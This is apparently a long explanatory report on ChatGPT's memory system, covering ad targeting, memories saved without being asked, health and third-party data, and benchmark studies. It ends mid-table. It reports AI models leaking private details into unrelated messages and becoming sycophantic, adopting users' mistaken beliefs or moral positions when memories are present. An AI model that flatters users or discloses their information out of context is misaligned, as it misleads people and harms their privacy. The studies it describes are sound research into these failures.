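Memory might still influence ads when a user turns off only "Past chats and memory". With personalized ads on, OpenAI says it can use the current chat, "including personalized model responses". For example, ChatGPT might remember that a user is vegetarian and answer a request for dinner ideas with three lentil recipes. The user never mentioned vegetarian food in that chat, but the recipes reflect the preference, and an ad for a vegetarian meal kit could follow. OpenAI doesn't explain whether turning off "Past chats and memory" prevents this. Turning off "Personalize ads" looks safer, because OpenAI lists personalized responses only among the material it can use while that setting is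 on.

European users have more protection at first, because OpenAI did not launch personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland when it introduced them elsewhere. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that chooses ads based on the current topic, the user's general location and the type of device. OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalized ads begin. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) finds that, under the EU privacy policy, personalized ads rely on the user's consent and explicitly draw on earlier chats. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent.

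OpenAI says advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks. But Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media in which advertisers could upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and target the ChatGPT users who matched. OpenAI told 404 Media that a list must match at least 25,000 users before it can be targeted, and that advertisers can't see who matched. This lets advertisers choose their audience by identity as well as by topic, without giving them access to anyone's memories.

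In January 2026, before the ads launched, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI that advertising on ChatGPT could deceive users, "play upon their emotional connection with the chatbot" and undermine their privacy. In *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement*, his office also warned that companies could weave ads into a chatbot's replies so that users couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI addresses that last concern by labeling ads, placing them apart from the answer and running them on systems separate from the chat model. The privacy concern remains, because the system can still choose ads based on what people tell ChatGPT.

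The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, made a similar objection in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI’s Announcement of ChatGPT’s Advertising Pivot* (2026). Its legal director, Sarah Kay Wiley, said OpenAI would "monetize users' most intimate chat data". OpenAI answers such criticism by saying that it never sells user data to advertisers. Both statements can be true, since a company can make money by using private information to place ads without sharing it with advertisers. The objection is stronger now than it was in January because Dreaming collects more of what Free users mention in passing.

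OpenAI doesn't target ads using medical records that people connect to ChatGPT's Health feature, or conversations that draw on those records. If someone mentions an illness in an ordinary chat, OpenAI promises only that ads won't appear near the health conversation and that advertisers won't receive the information. Its help page doesn't rule out using a memory of the illness to choose an ad in a later chat about something else.

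## What ChatGPT stores about people without being asked

Two groups of researchers checked chat histories donated by real users, and both found a request behind fewer than one in twenty saved memories. This contrasts with OpenAI's account that saved memories relied on strong cues, which suggests that users dictated most of them. Both groups searched for request words, so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways, and users may also have welcomed memories they didn't request.

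### The donated chat histories

ChatGPT users can download their conversations. In the histories that the researchers collected, ChatGPT added to its saved memory list through an internal tool called "bio", and each update left a line in the downloaded file. Researchers can find these lines, read the memory and see what the user had typed just before.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people and found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of them. About a third of the 80 were in the United States, and most of the rest were in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Their histories come from a larger collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). That study recruited 300 people on Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and had them request their data under the GDPR,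 the EU's data protection law. Each donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and received $5 for the conversations.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied health information in ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had collected the histories for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) from 1,252 people on Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Zaman and Hoque excluded the lightest users, which left 1,057 people and 179,057 conversations. They found memories for 766 people and grouped the memories from each conversation into one log, for a total of 7,051 logs.

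Both samples consist of people who do paid tasks online and were willing to hand over years of chats, so they exclude anyone who considers their chats too private to sell.

### Who starts a memory

Dash and colleagues searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "add to memory". They found such phrases in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of memories on its own. The search detected requests from only 25 people.

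A word search counts some messages that aren't requests and misses some that are. "I can't remember the name of that film" contains a request word but isn't a request. "From now on, use metric units" is an instruction for later chats but contains none of the phrases in the paper. If someone asks ChatGPT to keep track of every character in their novel and then describes ten of them in separate messages, the search can link the request only to the first. Dash and colleagues also list only English phrases, while 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages. An Italian who typed "ricordati che sono vegetariano" (remember that I'm vegetarian) would have counted as not asking.

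Zaman and Hoque searched for request phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English, and allowed approximate matches to catch typos and mixed spellings. They found that users had asked for 4.64% of updates, so the English-only search probably didn't distort the earlier figure much.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a much lower figure from what appears to be the same group of donors. Only 0.6% of 12,112 memories, counted individually, showed any sign of a request. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and doesn't explain how it identified requests. The two figures differ sevenfold on much the same data, so the exact percentage depends heavily on the method. But the general finding is hard to overturn, because even if the word searches missed four out of five requests, ChatGPT would still have written more than three quarters of the memories without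 being asked.

The "strong cues" in OpenAI's account therefore can't have been mostly requests. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user only had to type "I prefer work life balance" for ChatGPT to save "User prefers work-life balance".

OpenAI had disclosed this behavior, though not very clearly. On 23 January 2026, its memory FAQ described saved memories as details that users had "directly told ChatGPT to remember". A few lines later, it added that if someone shares something useful, "ChatGPT may save those details as a memory without you needing to ask". Zaman and Hoque argue that the 95% figure contradicts OpenAI's promise of user control, but they give little weight to the second statement. OpenAI's current help page defines saved memories to include both details users ask ChatGPT to remember and details that it "saves as useful context".

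### Memories people didn't ask for but may want

Much of the appeal of memory is that users don't have to tell ChatGPT what to remember. OpenAI's Wadsworth Kaplan told Axios about asking ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed it was a good idea.

Neither Dash and colleagues nor Zaman and Hoque showed donors their memories and asked which ones they would keep, so it is unknown how many of the unrequested memories were unwelcome.

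Interviews suggest that people find ChatGPT's memory convenient but often dislike what it has stored about them. *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them. They still saw memory as good for building a relationship. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27. They liked not having to repeat themselves during a long assignment, but they wanted ChatGPT to ask for consent when it creates a memory and to give them control over anything it infers.

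Some of those 18 people believed that memory ended with the conversation. Users who believe this don't agree to a lasting memory just by continuing to chat, and they have no reason to look for one in the settings.

### Names, jobs and other people

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to compare each memory with the GDPR's definition of personal data, which includes names, addresses and facts about someone's social or economic identity. GPT-4o classified 28% of memories as containing personal data, and 91% of participants had at least one such memory. It classified 7% of memories as containing "special-category" data, the GDPR's term for information that gets extra protection, such as details about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. More than half of the participants had at least one memory containing special-category data.

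These percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers labeled 100 English memories by hand, and their labels matched each other's 88% of the time but GPT-4o's only 74%.

In Garimella's count, about 65% of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works, such as wanting concise replies. Names appeared in 14.6%. ChatGPT clearly should not have saved a few of the memories. Two contained login credentials word for word, including a database username and password from a student's homework.

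Garimella also found that 703 memories, or 5.8%, identified someone other than the user. These memories recorded details such as children's names and ages, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behavior, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one. The people identified may never have used ChatGPT, and they have no way of knowing that the memories exist and no settings page where they could delete them.

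Memories can also reveal more together than separately. A home city, an employer and a wife's first name may be enough to find someone on LinkedIn. Among 577 people with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of being identified from their full list of memories, and 13 people at high risk. Garimella did the analysis in a few hours, mostly with AI tools, and warns that the results may not be fully correct.

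### Health information

OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found that health was the most common kind of special-category data. It appeared in about 4% of all memories, and 35% of participants had at least one health memory. One entry, in Italian, recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. Garimella found 23 memories that amounted to medical records, including one that listed six drugs, most with doses.

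Dash and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 90 health memories users had requested. It is very unlikely that almost all of them were requested, because there were only 84 detected requests in total, so these users would have had to ask ChatGPT to remember their health and practically nothing else.

Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of the logs, a far higher share. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to label the logs for seven types of health information.

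| Type of information | Memory logs | Share of all 7,051 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation | 1,805 | 25.6% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep and similar habits | 496 | 7.0% |
| Names of hospitals, clinics or doctors | 187 | 2.7% |
| Stigmatized conditions, such as addiction or HIV | 135 | 1.9% |
| Symptoms and physical state | 125 | 1.8% |
| Living conditions that affect health | 83 | 1.2% |
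| Direct identifiers, such as patient record numbers | 68 | 1.0% |
| All types | 2,899 | 41.1% |

Most of these logs contain little that people would call health information. The scheme counts age, gender and occupation because people mention them when they ask medical questions. That makes sense for a conversation, but a stored memory that someone is a 30-year-old teacher may no longer have any connection to the medical question. Without age, gender and occupation, the share counted as health information falls to 15.5%.

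The risk scores also cast doubt on the 41%. Llama rated each log from 1 to 5, where 1 means the user shared no personal health data. It gave 5,760 logs a 1 and only 1,291 a higher score, so at least 1,608 of the 2,899 logs labeled as health-related have a score that contradicts their label. The model's instructions may be the cause, since they list seven health labels but none for "no health information". An estimate of 15% to 18% is easier to defend. The share of individual memories that contain health information is probably lower still, because a single health detail marks the whole log.

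Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of the model's answers by hand and accepted 94%. But they were reviewing labels and explanations the model had written, which makes agreement easier. They also don't report how many of the 200 were memories and how many were conversations.

Llama rated only 256 logs, or 3.63%, as high or extreme risk, mainly because they included clinic names, patient numbers or stigmatized conditions. Ordinary conversations received these ratings at almost the same rate, 3.62%, so Zaman and Hoque's data don't support their argument that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. Symptoms made up 16% of the health information in conversations but only 4% of it in memories, so the old system seems not to have saved many temporary complaints.

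Zaman and Hoque have a better argument about how long the information lasts. In one of their examples, a memory describes a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. If that user asked about a cough in March and recovered in a week, the memory would still describe them as ill in December. The examples contain invented details to protect the donors, and they don't count how often ChatGPT recorded a temporary symptom as a permanent one.

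### Goals, feelings and beliefs

Dash and colleagues found what they call psychological information in 52% of memories. They looked for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs. One memory recorded that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

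The 52% measures how often memories mention what people want or feel, whether ChatGPT inferred it or the user said it. The researchers told GPT-4o to count only mental states that a memory expressed or clearly implied. About 38% of all memories recorded a desire, and 7% recorded an emotion. The researchers' definition of a desire includes any preference or goal, so "User prefers work-life balance" would qualify. These labels seem more reliable than those for personal data, since the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time when they checked a sample.

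### How well memories matched what people said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were grounded directly in what users had written, but their measure is weak. It is the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's text, and a long chat history contains most common words. The comparison for the 84% figure also included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, so a word like "user", which begins many entries, would match automatically. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%.

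In a more useful test, GPT-4o read the user's messages and earlier memories and judged whether each new memory followed from them. It rated 77% of the new memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with about 94% of its ratings.

Some of the low ratings were too low. The judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded, so when someone attached a file and asked for a cover letter, it rated a memory of their name as unsupported. In other cases, ChatGPT had read too much into a message. It turned a request for bands like Nirvana into "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but not something the user said. Other ratings may have been too high, because an early mistake in the list could make a later one look well supported.

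Even so, about nine in ten memories were at least fair inferences. That is better than the result for the two systems Liu and Zhao examined, although the methods differ. It also means the personal details in these lists are mostly true.

### Why dreaming makes the question larger

The dataset Dash and colleagues used ends in January 2026 at the latest, and Zaman and Hoque's ends in February, so neither reaches June 2026. Both groups counted only what ChatGPT wrote to the saved memory list, so their figures also exclude anything Dreaming V0 had gathered from chat history since April 2025. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's dreaming announcement at the start of their paper but state that their results concern the legacy system.

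Researchers can't easily repeat the exercise on the new system because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the current data download no longer includes memory entries. They can still run audits with invented users. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found in June and July 2026 that five assistants, including ChatGPT, stored personal and health details from chats without being asked to.

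The old system saved a memory from only about 4% of conversations in the data from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, although some of those conversations took place before the feature existed or with memory off. Dreaming can also draw on conversations that the old system would not have saved anything from, and it doesn't need a cue. Almost everything it writes will therefore be unrequested, so counting request words will no longer be very informative.

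Because dreaming combines chats, it could also record things that users never said. Someone might ask about morning nausea in one conversation, prenatal vitamins in another and parental leave in a third, and ChatGPT could then store a memory that she is pregnant. OpenAI hasn't said whether dreaming makes such inferences.

Dash and colleagues tried to estimate what a less selective system would store. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and ran them on about 13,600 messages, most of which had produced no memory. The share of memories with sensitive information rose modestly, from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The amount of sensitive information would grow much more, because the test covered far more messages than the 2,050 real memories. The researchers had kept mostly messages with personal data, so the result doesn't describe a typical chat.

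They also tested a tool that rewords messages to reveal less about the user. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, nearly all the reworded versions revealed less, and ChatGPT's answers stayed similar. Users can also reword their messages by hand. Rewording may work less well against dreaming, because someone who asks about quitting cannabis every week reveals a good deal even without writing "I".

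It is unclear whether OpenAI's old rule about health details still applies. The current memory page warns only that "sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it". But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about a year-end feature, still said that ChatGPT is trained not to remember such information unless the user explicitly asks. To follow that rule, dreaming would have to skip every illness, prescription and lab result that users hadn't told ChatGPT to remember, even those they would be glad for it to use.

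## How remembered information reaches an answer

When ChatGPT answers a question, it has to pick from what it has stored, and it can overlook a useful memory or use one that doesn't belong. OpenAI lists the material ChatGPT can draw on but explains very little about how ChatGPT chooses from it.

### From question to reply

ChatGPT first has to judge whether knowing more about the user would help it answer. According to OpenAI, it looks for personal context "when it is likely to improve a response" rather than searching the user's history for every response. A question about where to have dinner on Friday should prompt a search, since the answer depends on where the user lives and what they eat, but a request to convert five miles to kilometers shouldn't. OpenAI hasn't said whether the model that writes the answer makes this judgment or a separate system does.

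Some memories may reach the model without any search. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts, the hidden instructions that precede a chat, that outsiders have extracted from commercial assistants. These prompts suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's template from September 2025, which included an instruction to consider the memories when constructing a response. OpenAI hasn't said whether Dreaming V3 works the same way. If it does, the model receives the user's profile even with the question about miles, and only the search through older chats is optional.

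For the dinner question, ChatGPT can look in past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. A past chat might show that the user is vegetarian, and an email might show that a friend is flying in that evening. OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT ranks these results, how many it passes to the model, or which it follows when a custom instruction conflicts with an old chat.

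ChatGPT may then add remembered details to a web search. OpenAI gives location and diet as examples, so "restaurants open Friday" could become "vegetarian restaurants near Portola Valley open Friday". An outdated memory can make the results worse without the user noticing. For example, someone who has gone back to eating meat would get a list with no steakhouses. Finally, the model writes the reply, and a list of Sources may appear below it.

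### The underwater camera

In OpenAI's underwater camera demonstration, the user asks, "What would I need to buy to use TTL for my underwater photography setup?" TTL, short for "through the lens", is automatic flash exposure. The camera measures the light through its lens and sets the flash power. Underwater, TTL works only if the camera, the trigger in its waterproof housing and the flash units, or strobes, are compatible.

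Without memory, ChatGPT replies with a shopping checklist. It explains that some setups send the signal through optical fiber and others through an electrical cable, gives examples of combinations that work, and notes that the exact part numbers depend on the user's camera, housing and strobe. This is a reasonable guide for beginners, but the user still has to check whether the products work together, which is the difficult part.

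With memory, ChatGPT starts from the equipment the user owns: a Sony A1 II in a Nauticam housing, with a Backscatter Mini Flash 3 and Inon Z-330 strobes. It finds on product pages that TTL requires a Backscatter trigger for the Mini Flash 3 and a UW Technics converter for the Z-330. Probably no single trigger provides TTL for both. ChatGPT recommends the Backscatter trigger because the user shoots macro (extreme close-ups), and suggests setting the Z-330s by hand.

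ChatGPT used the equipment list to check compatibility, and the detail about macro to make a choice that the equipment alone didn't determine. It states both in its reply, so a user who sold the Mini Flash 3 last month can catch the mistake before ordering a part for it.

The phrase "my underwater photography setup" in the question makes it easy for ChatGPT to recognize that there is something to look up. OpenAI builds one of its memory tests from similar examples and rewards the model for using the relevant context correctly. Many requests contain no such hint, and ChatGPT should answer some of them without using its memories.

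### Instructions, constraints and implied preferences

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of preference that memory should carry into later chats. One is an instruction about how ChatGPT should respond, such as "don't bring up Stan again". To obey it, ChatGPT has to keep some record of Stan. If the instruction were lost while old chats about him remained searchable, ChatGPT could mention him again.

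Another kind is a personal preference or constraint, such as "I'm vegetarian". It applies to many questions and is easy to test, because a researcher can ask for meal ideas and check them for meat. The last kind is a fact that only implies what the user wants, such as "I live near San Francisco", which makes local suggestions more useful. ChatGPT has to work out when that fact is relevant, since it matters for a question about takeout but not for an explanation of photosynthesis.

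A second demonstration shows how preferences change a plan. The user wants help with a few free days after a work trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa, with dinner on the first night at a hawker center, a large hall of food stalls. With memory, it sets aside a day for wildlife parks, favors restaurants that take reservations because the user dislikes cramped solo seating, and looks only for hotels with strong air conditioning. It also says it would skip Sentosa unless the user wants a beach.

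### Safety notes that work with memory off

ChatGPT can also use earlier conversations for safety, and the memory settings don't control this. For example, someone might write in one chat that they want to hurt a former partner, then a few days later ask in another how to find out where a person lives, a question that looks ordinary by itself.

For such cases, OpenAI developed what it calls safety summaries. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. When ChatGPT uses a note, it may try to calm the situation, refuse to give harmful details or direct the user toward help. OpenAI says the notes aren't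 meant for personalization or long-term memory and that it keeps them for a limited time, but it doesn't say how long.

According to OpenAI's help page, turning off Memory or personalization doesn't stop "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", which can also occur in temporary chats. Safety summaries fit that description, though the page doesn't mention them by name.

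OpenAI tested the approach on simulated high-risk conversations. When the warning signs were spread across several chats, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so these figures don't show how often the model still responds badly. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

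The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a note could misstate why a novelist asked about poisons for a plot. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct these notes.

### True memories in the wrong setting

A person's high blood pressure belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to their financial adviser. Under privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting, even if the information is true and the same person shares it freely elsewhere. Memory makes this mistake easier to make because it can give the model facts from every part of someone's life at once.

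Researchers have measured the problem, but none of the studies below tested Dreaming V3. These studies supplied memories to models directly and tested only models released before June 2026.

*CIMemories*, a benchmark from Meta researchers that appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tests whether models respect these norms. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, about subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. They paired each person with about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 played three characters with different attitudes to privacy and labeled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three characters agreed. On average, a task had about 7 necessary details and 84 inappropriate ones.

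Each model received all of a person's memories in ChatGPT's September 2025 format and wrote every message five times. Another model then checked which details the messages stated in full. The "violation" score is the share of a person's details that the model disclosed at least once in a task where it shouldn't have. "Completeness" is the average share of necessary details it included.

| Model | Violation over five attempts | Completeness |
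|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In a lease negotiation, a tenant's message to the landlord mentioned a suspended nursing license. A message to an emergency room included the amount of a withheld bonus, and one to a company's benefits coordinator included the case number of a divorce. Models often chose the right subject but shared too many details about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, but over five attempts it also disclosed 14.3% of those the office didn't need.

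GPT-5's 25.1% doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. The score counts details, and it accumulates. After one attempt at one task, GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1% of a person's details. After one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the figure was 9.6%, and five attempts at each brought it to 25.1%. If a detail has probability *p* of slipping into any one message, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* messages is

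1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the chance *p* of a disclosure in any one message is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one disclosure over 200 messages is about 18%. A model that rarely discloses anything in a single letter can therefore still disclose a good deal about someone who uses it for years. Most people read a letter before they send it and can delete the sentence about the nursing license, but they lose that chance if an assistant sends email on its own.

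The benchmark's weaknesses include its fictional people and its use of an AI model to decide what was appropriate. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also objects that many of the memories make sense only alongside others and that a large part of the published data has no labels. Some labels are missing because Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left a detail unlabeled when the three characters disagreed. Their averages suggest that this leaves well over a third of a person's details unlabeled in a typical task.

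Irrelevant memories can also spoil an answer that only the user reads. For example, someone with a nut allergy might ask which snacks to buy for a friend and get only nut-free suggestions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions, each paired with memories, some of them from unrelated parts of the user's life. A model failed a question if an irrelevant memory intruded on at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18% and Gemini 3 Pro on 59.5%. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause models to fail.

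### Keeping irrelevant memories out

OpenAI's approach of looking for context only when it is likely to help is a form of relevance filtering. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two simple relevance filters. The first passed on only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. As they raised the threshold, intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but the model's failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. The second filter used another language model to choose the memories. It cut intrusions from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%, a much better trade-off, though most of the intrusions remained.

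Finding the most useful memory takes work partly because it may have little in common with the question's wording. For example, "I live near San Francisco" doesn't resemble "find me some takeout", yet the answer depends on it.

Instructions to the model involve a similar trade-off. Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only what was necessary or, in a stricter version, the absolute minimum. Violations fell, but so did completeness, because the model wrote less about the person. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance from instructions that an automated method had refined using examples of failures. The refined instructions had the model sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant before using them.

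Users can select "Don't mention this again" or tell ChatGPT not to use something. OpenAI says the button "reduces future references", which is not a guarantee, and leaves the original source in place. The option suits a topic like Stan, which the user never wants to see. It is less suited to the nursing license, which the user may want ChatGPT to mention to a lawyer but not to a landlord.

Training can improve or weaken a model's judgment about which memories to share. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to make this judgment and kept its violations on the CIMemories tasks below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness could make the judgment worse. In one of its examples, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

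A model should still use memories when they help. For example, omitting the applicant's income from a loan application protects their privacy but makes the application fail. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions for which memory was helpful, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use it fully on only 2% of them. GPT-5.2, which let in the fewest irrelevant memories, failed on 23%. Across all 18 models, the ability to use helpful memories was only weakly related to the tendency to misuse unhelpful ones, so improving one need not worsen the other.

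### When memory makes a model too agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. In 2025, when OpenAI explained why an April update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, it said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison (2025), already suspicious of the memory feature, concluded that it might have contributed but wasn't definitely the cause.

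*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

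Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
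| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Other results support this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and even unrelated, artificial conversations made three of the models more agreeable. Information about the user therefore does not fully explain why the models agreed.

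Knowledge of the user did affect political explanations. The students rated how closely explanations of policies on topics such as immigration and taxes reflected their own views. Conversation history made the explanations closer to those views only when the model could infer them accurately. The researchers tested this with only two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and did not use memory profiles.

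*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 still has the problem, although GPT-5.1's results might suggest that newer OpenAI models have overcome it. The researchers had a simulated user express a mistaken belief in one conversation and later ask a model a question it would get wrong if it relied on that belief. They used 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas with widely accepted answers. They measured the share of questions that the model had answered correctly on its own but now answered with the user's mistake.

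When GPT-5.2 had the whole earlier conversation, it adopted the mistake on 1.1% of the science questions and 5.7% of the moral ones. With memories from the memory product Mem0, the rates were 3.5% and 41.2%. On the moral questions, the rates were 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep, two other memory products. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

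The two studies gave models different kinds of memory, which may explain why GPT-5.1 held steady and GPT-5.2 didn't. Jain and colleagues' profiles described students in general and were unlikely to mention the conflict, while Bensal and colleagues' memories contained the user's opinion on the point at issue. ChatGPT's memory could contain both kinds of information, and the recorded opinions seem to be the greater risk.

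### Corrections that memory leaves out

Bensal and colleagues traced much of the effect to the step that turns a conversation into memories. If a user claims that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a system that records only facts about the user may store the claim and drop the explanation. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had argued against the user (42.1%) or been supportive (43.7%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user conceded the point.

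The same mechanism can also help. When the simulated user was right and the model had been wrong, the user's earlier statements led the model to correct 38% to 43% of its science errors and 72% to 87% of its moral errors. A model that ignored all user beliefs would not make these corrections.

Filtering memories by relevance reduces sycophancy less than it reduces intrusive memories, because a user's mistaken belief about colds is relevant to a question about colds. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, sycophancy barely changed when a second model selected the memories. Asking ChatGPT not to mention the belief may not help much either, since an answer can favor the belief without mentioning it.

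Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, which started with a rate of 41.0% on the moral questions. Warning the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5% but slightly worsened its recall of facts. Including the assistant's replies when extracting memories reduced it to 20.3%, although the system tended to record the correction as the user's belief. Replacing the extracted facts with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation worked best, reducing the rate to 12.8% and slightly improving recall.

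The success of prose summaries is mildly encouraging for dreaming, which also maintains a broad summary instead of a list of facts. But the researchers' method couldn't reconcile a new summary with older ones, and they expect it to perform worse as contradictions build up. OpenAI hasn't said whether dreaming records both sides of a conversation or only what the user says.

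## How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI claims that memory has improved based on three tests of its own. In those tests, the June 2026 system recalled facts, followed preferences and kept track of time much better than the two systems before it, but it still failed about 17% to almost 30% of the questions. The company published little about how it ran the tests.

### Three tests and three systems

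OpenAI modeled its test of factual recall on the underwater camera question. ChatGPT receives a prompt that it can answer well only by remembering something about the user, and OpenAI gives it credit if the reply "correctly uses the relevant context". Such a prompt is harder than "What camera do I own?" because ChatGPT has to identify the fact as relevant and then apply it.

The preference test measures whether ChatGPT's answers fit a user's remembered tastes and constraints. In OpenAI's example, a vegetarian asks for meal prep suggestions without mentioning their diet, and ChatGPT should suggest vegetarian meals.

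The third test uses prompts whose right answer changes over time. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday. By Sunday the party is over, so ChatGPT shouldn't offer to help with the invitations.

Some coverage describes this last test differently. Aesop Academy says it measures whether facts stay correct as a conversation history grows. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026) describes it as measuring whether ChatGPT finds the current version of a fact that has changed, such as the user's job. A user will probably mention a new job, but their age can change without their mentioning it. OpenAI describes the test as covering any prompt where time matters, and doesn't specify how many of the questions involve a change that the user reported.

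OpenAI compared three systems, each in its Plus and Pro version. The 2024 system used only saved memories, and the 2025 system added Dreaming V0. The 2026 system used Dreaming V3 without saved memories.

### The nine scores

OpenAI presented the results as charts, and several outlets reported the numbers.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and Dreaming V0 | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
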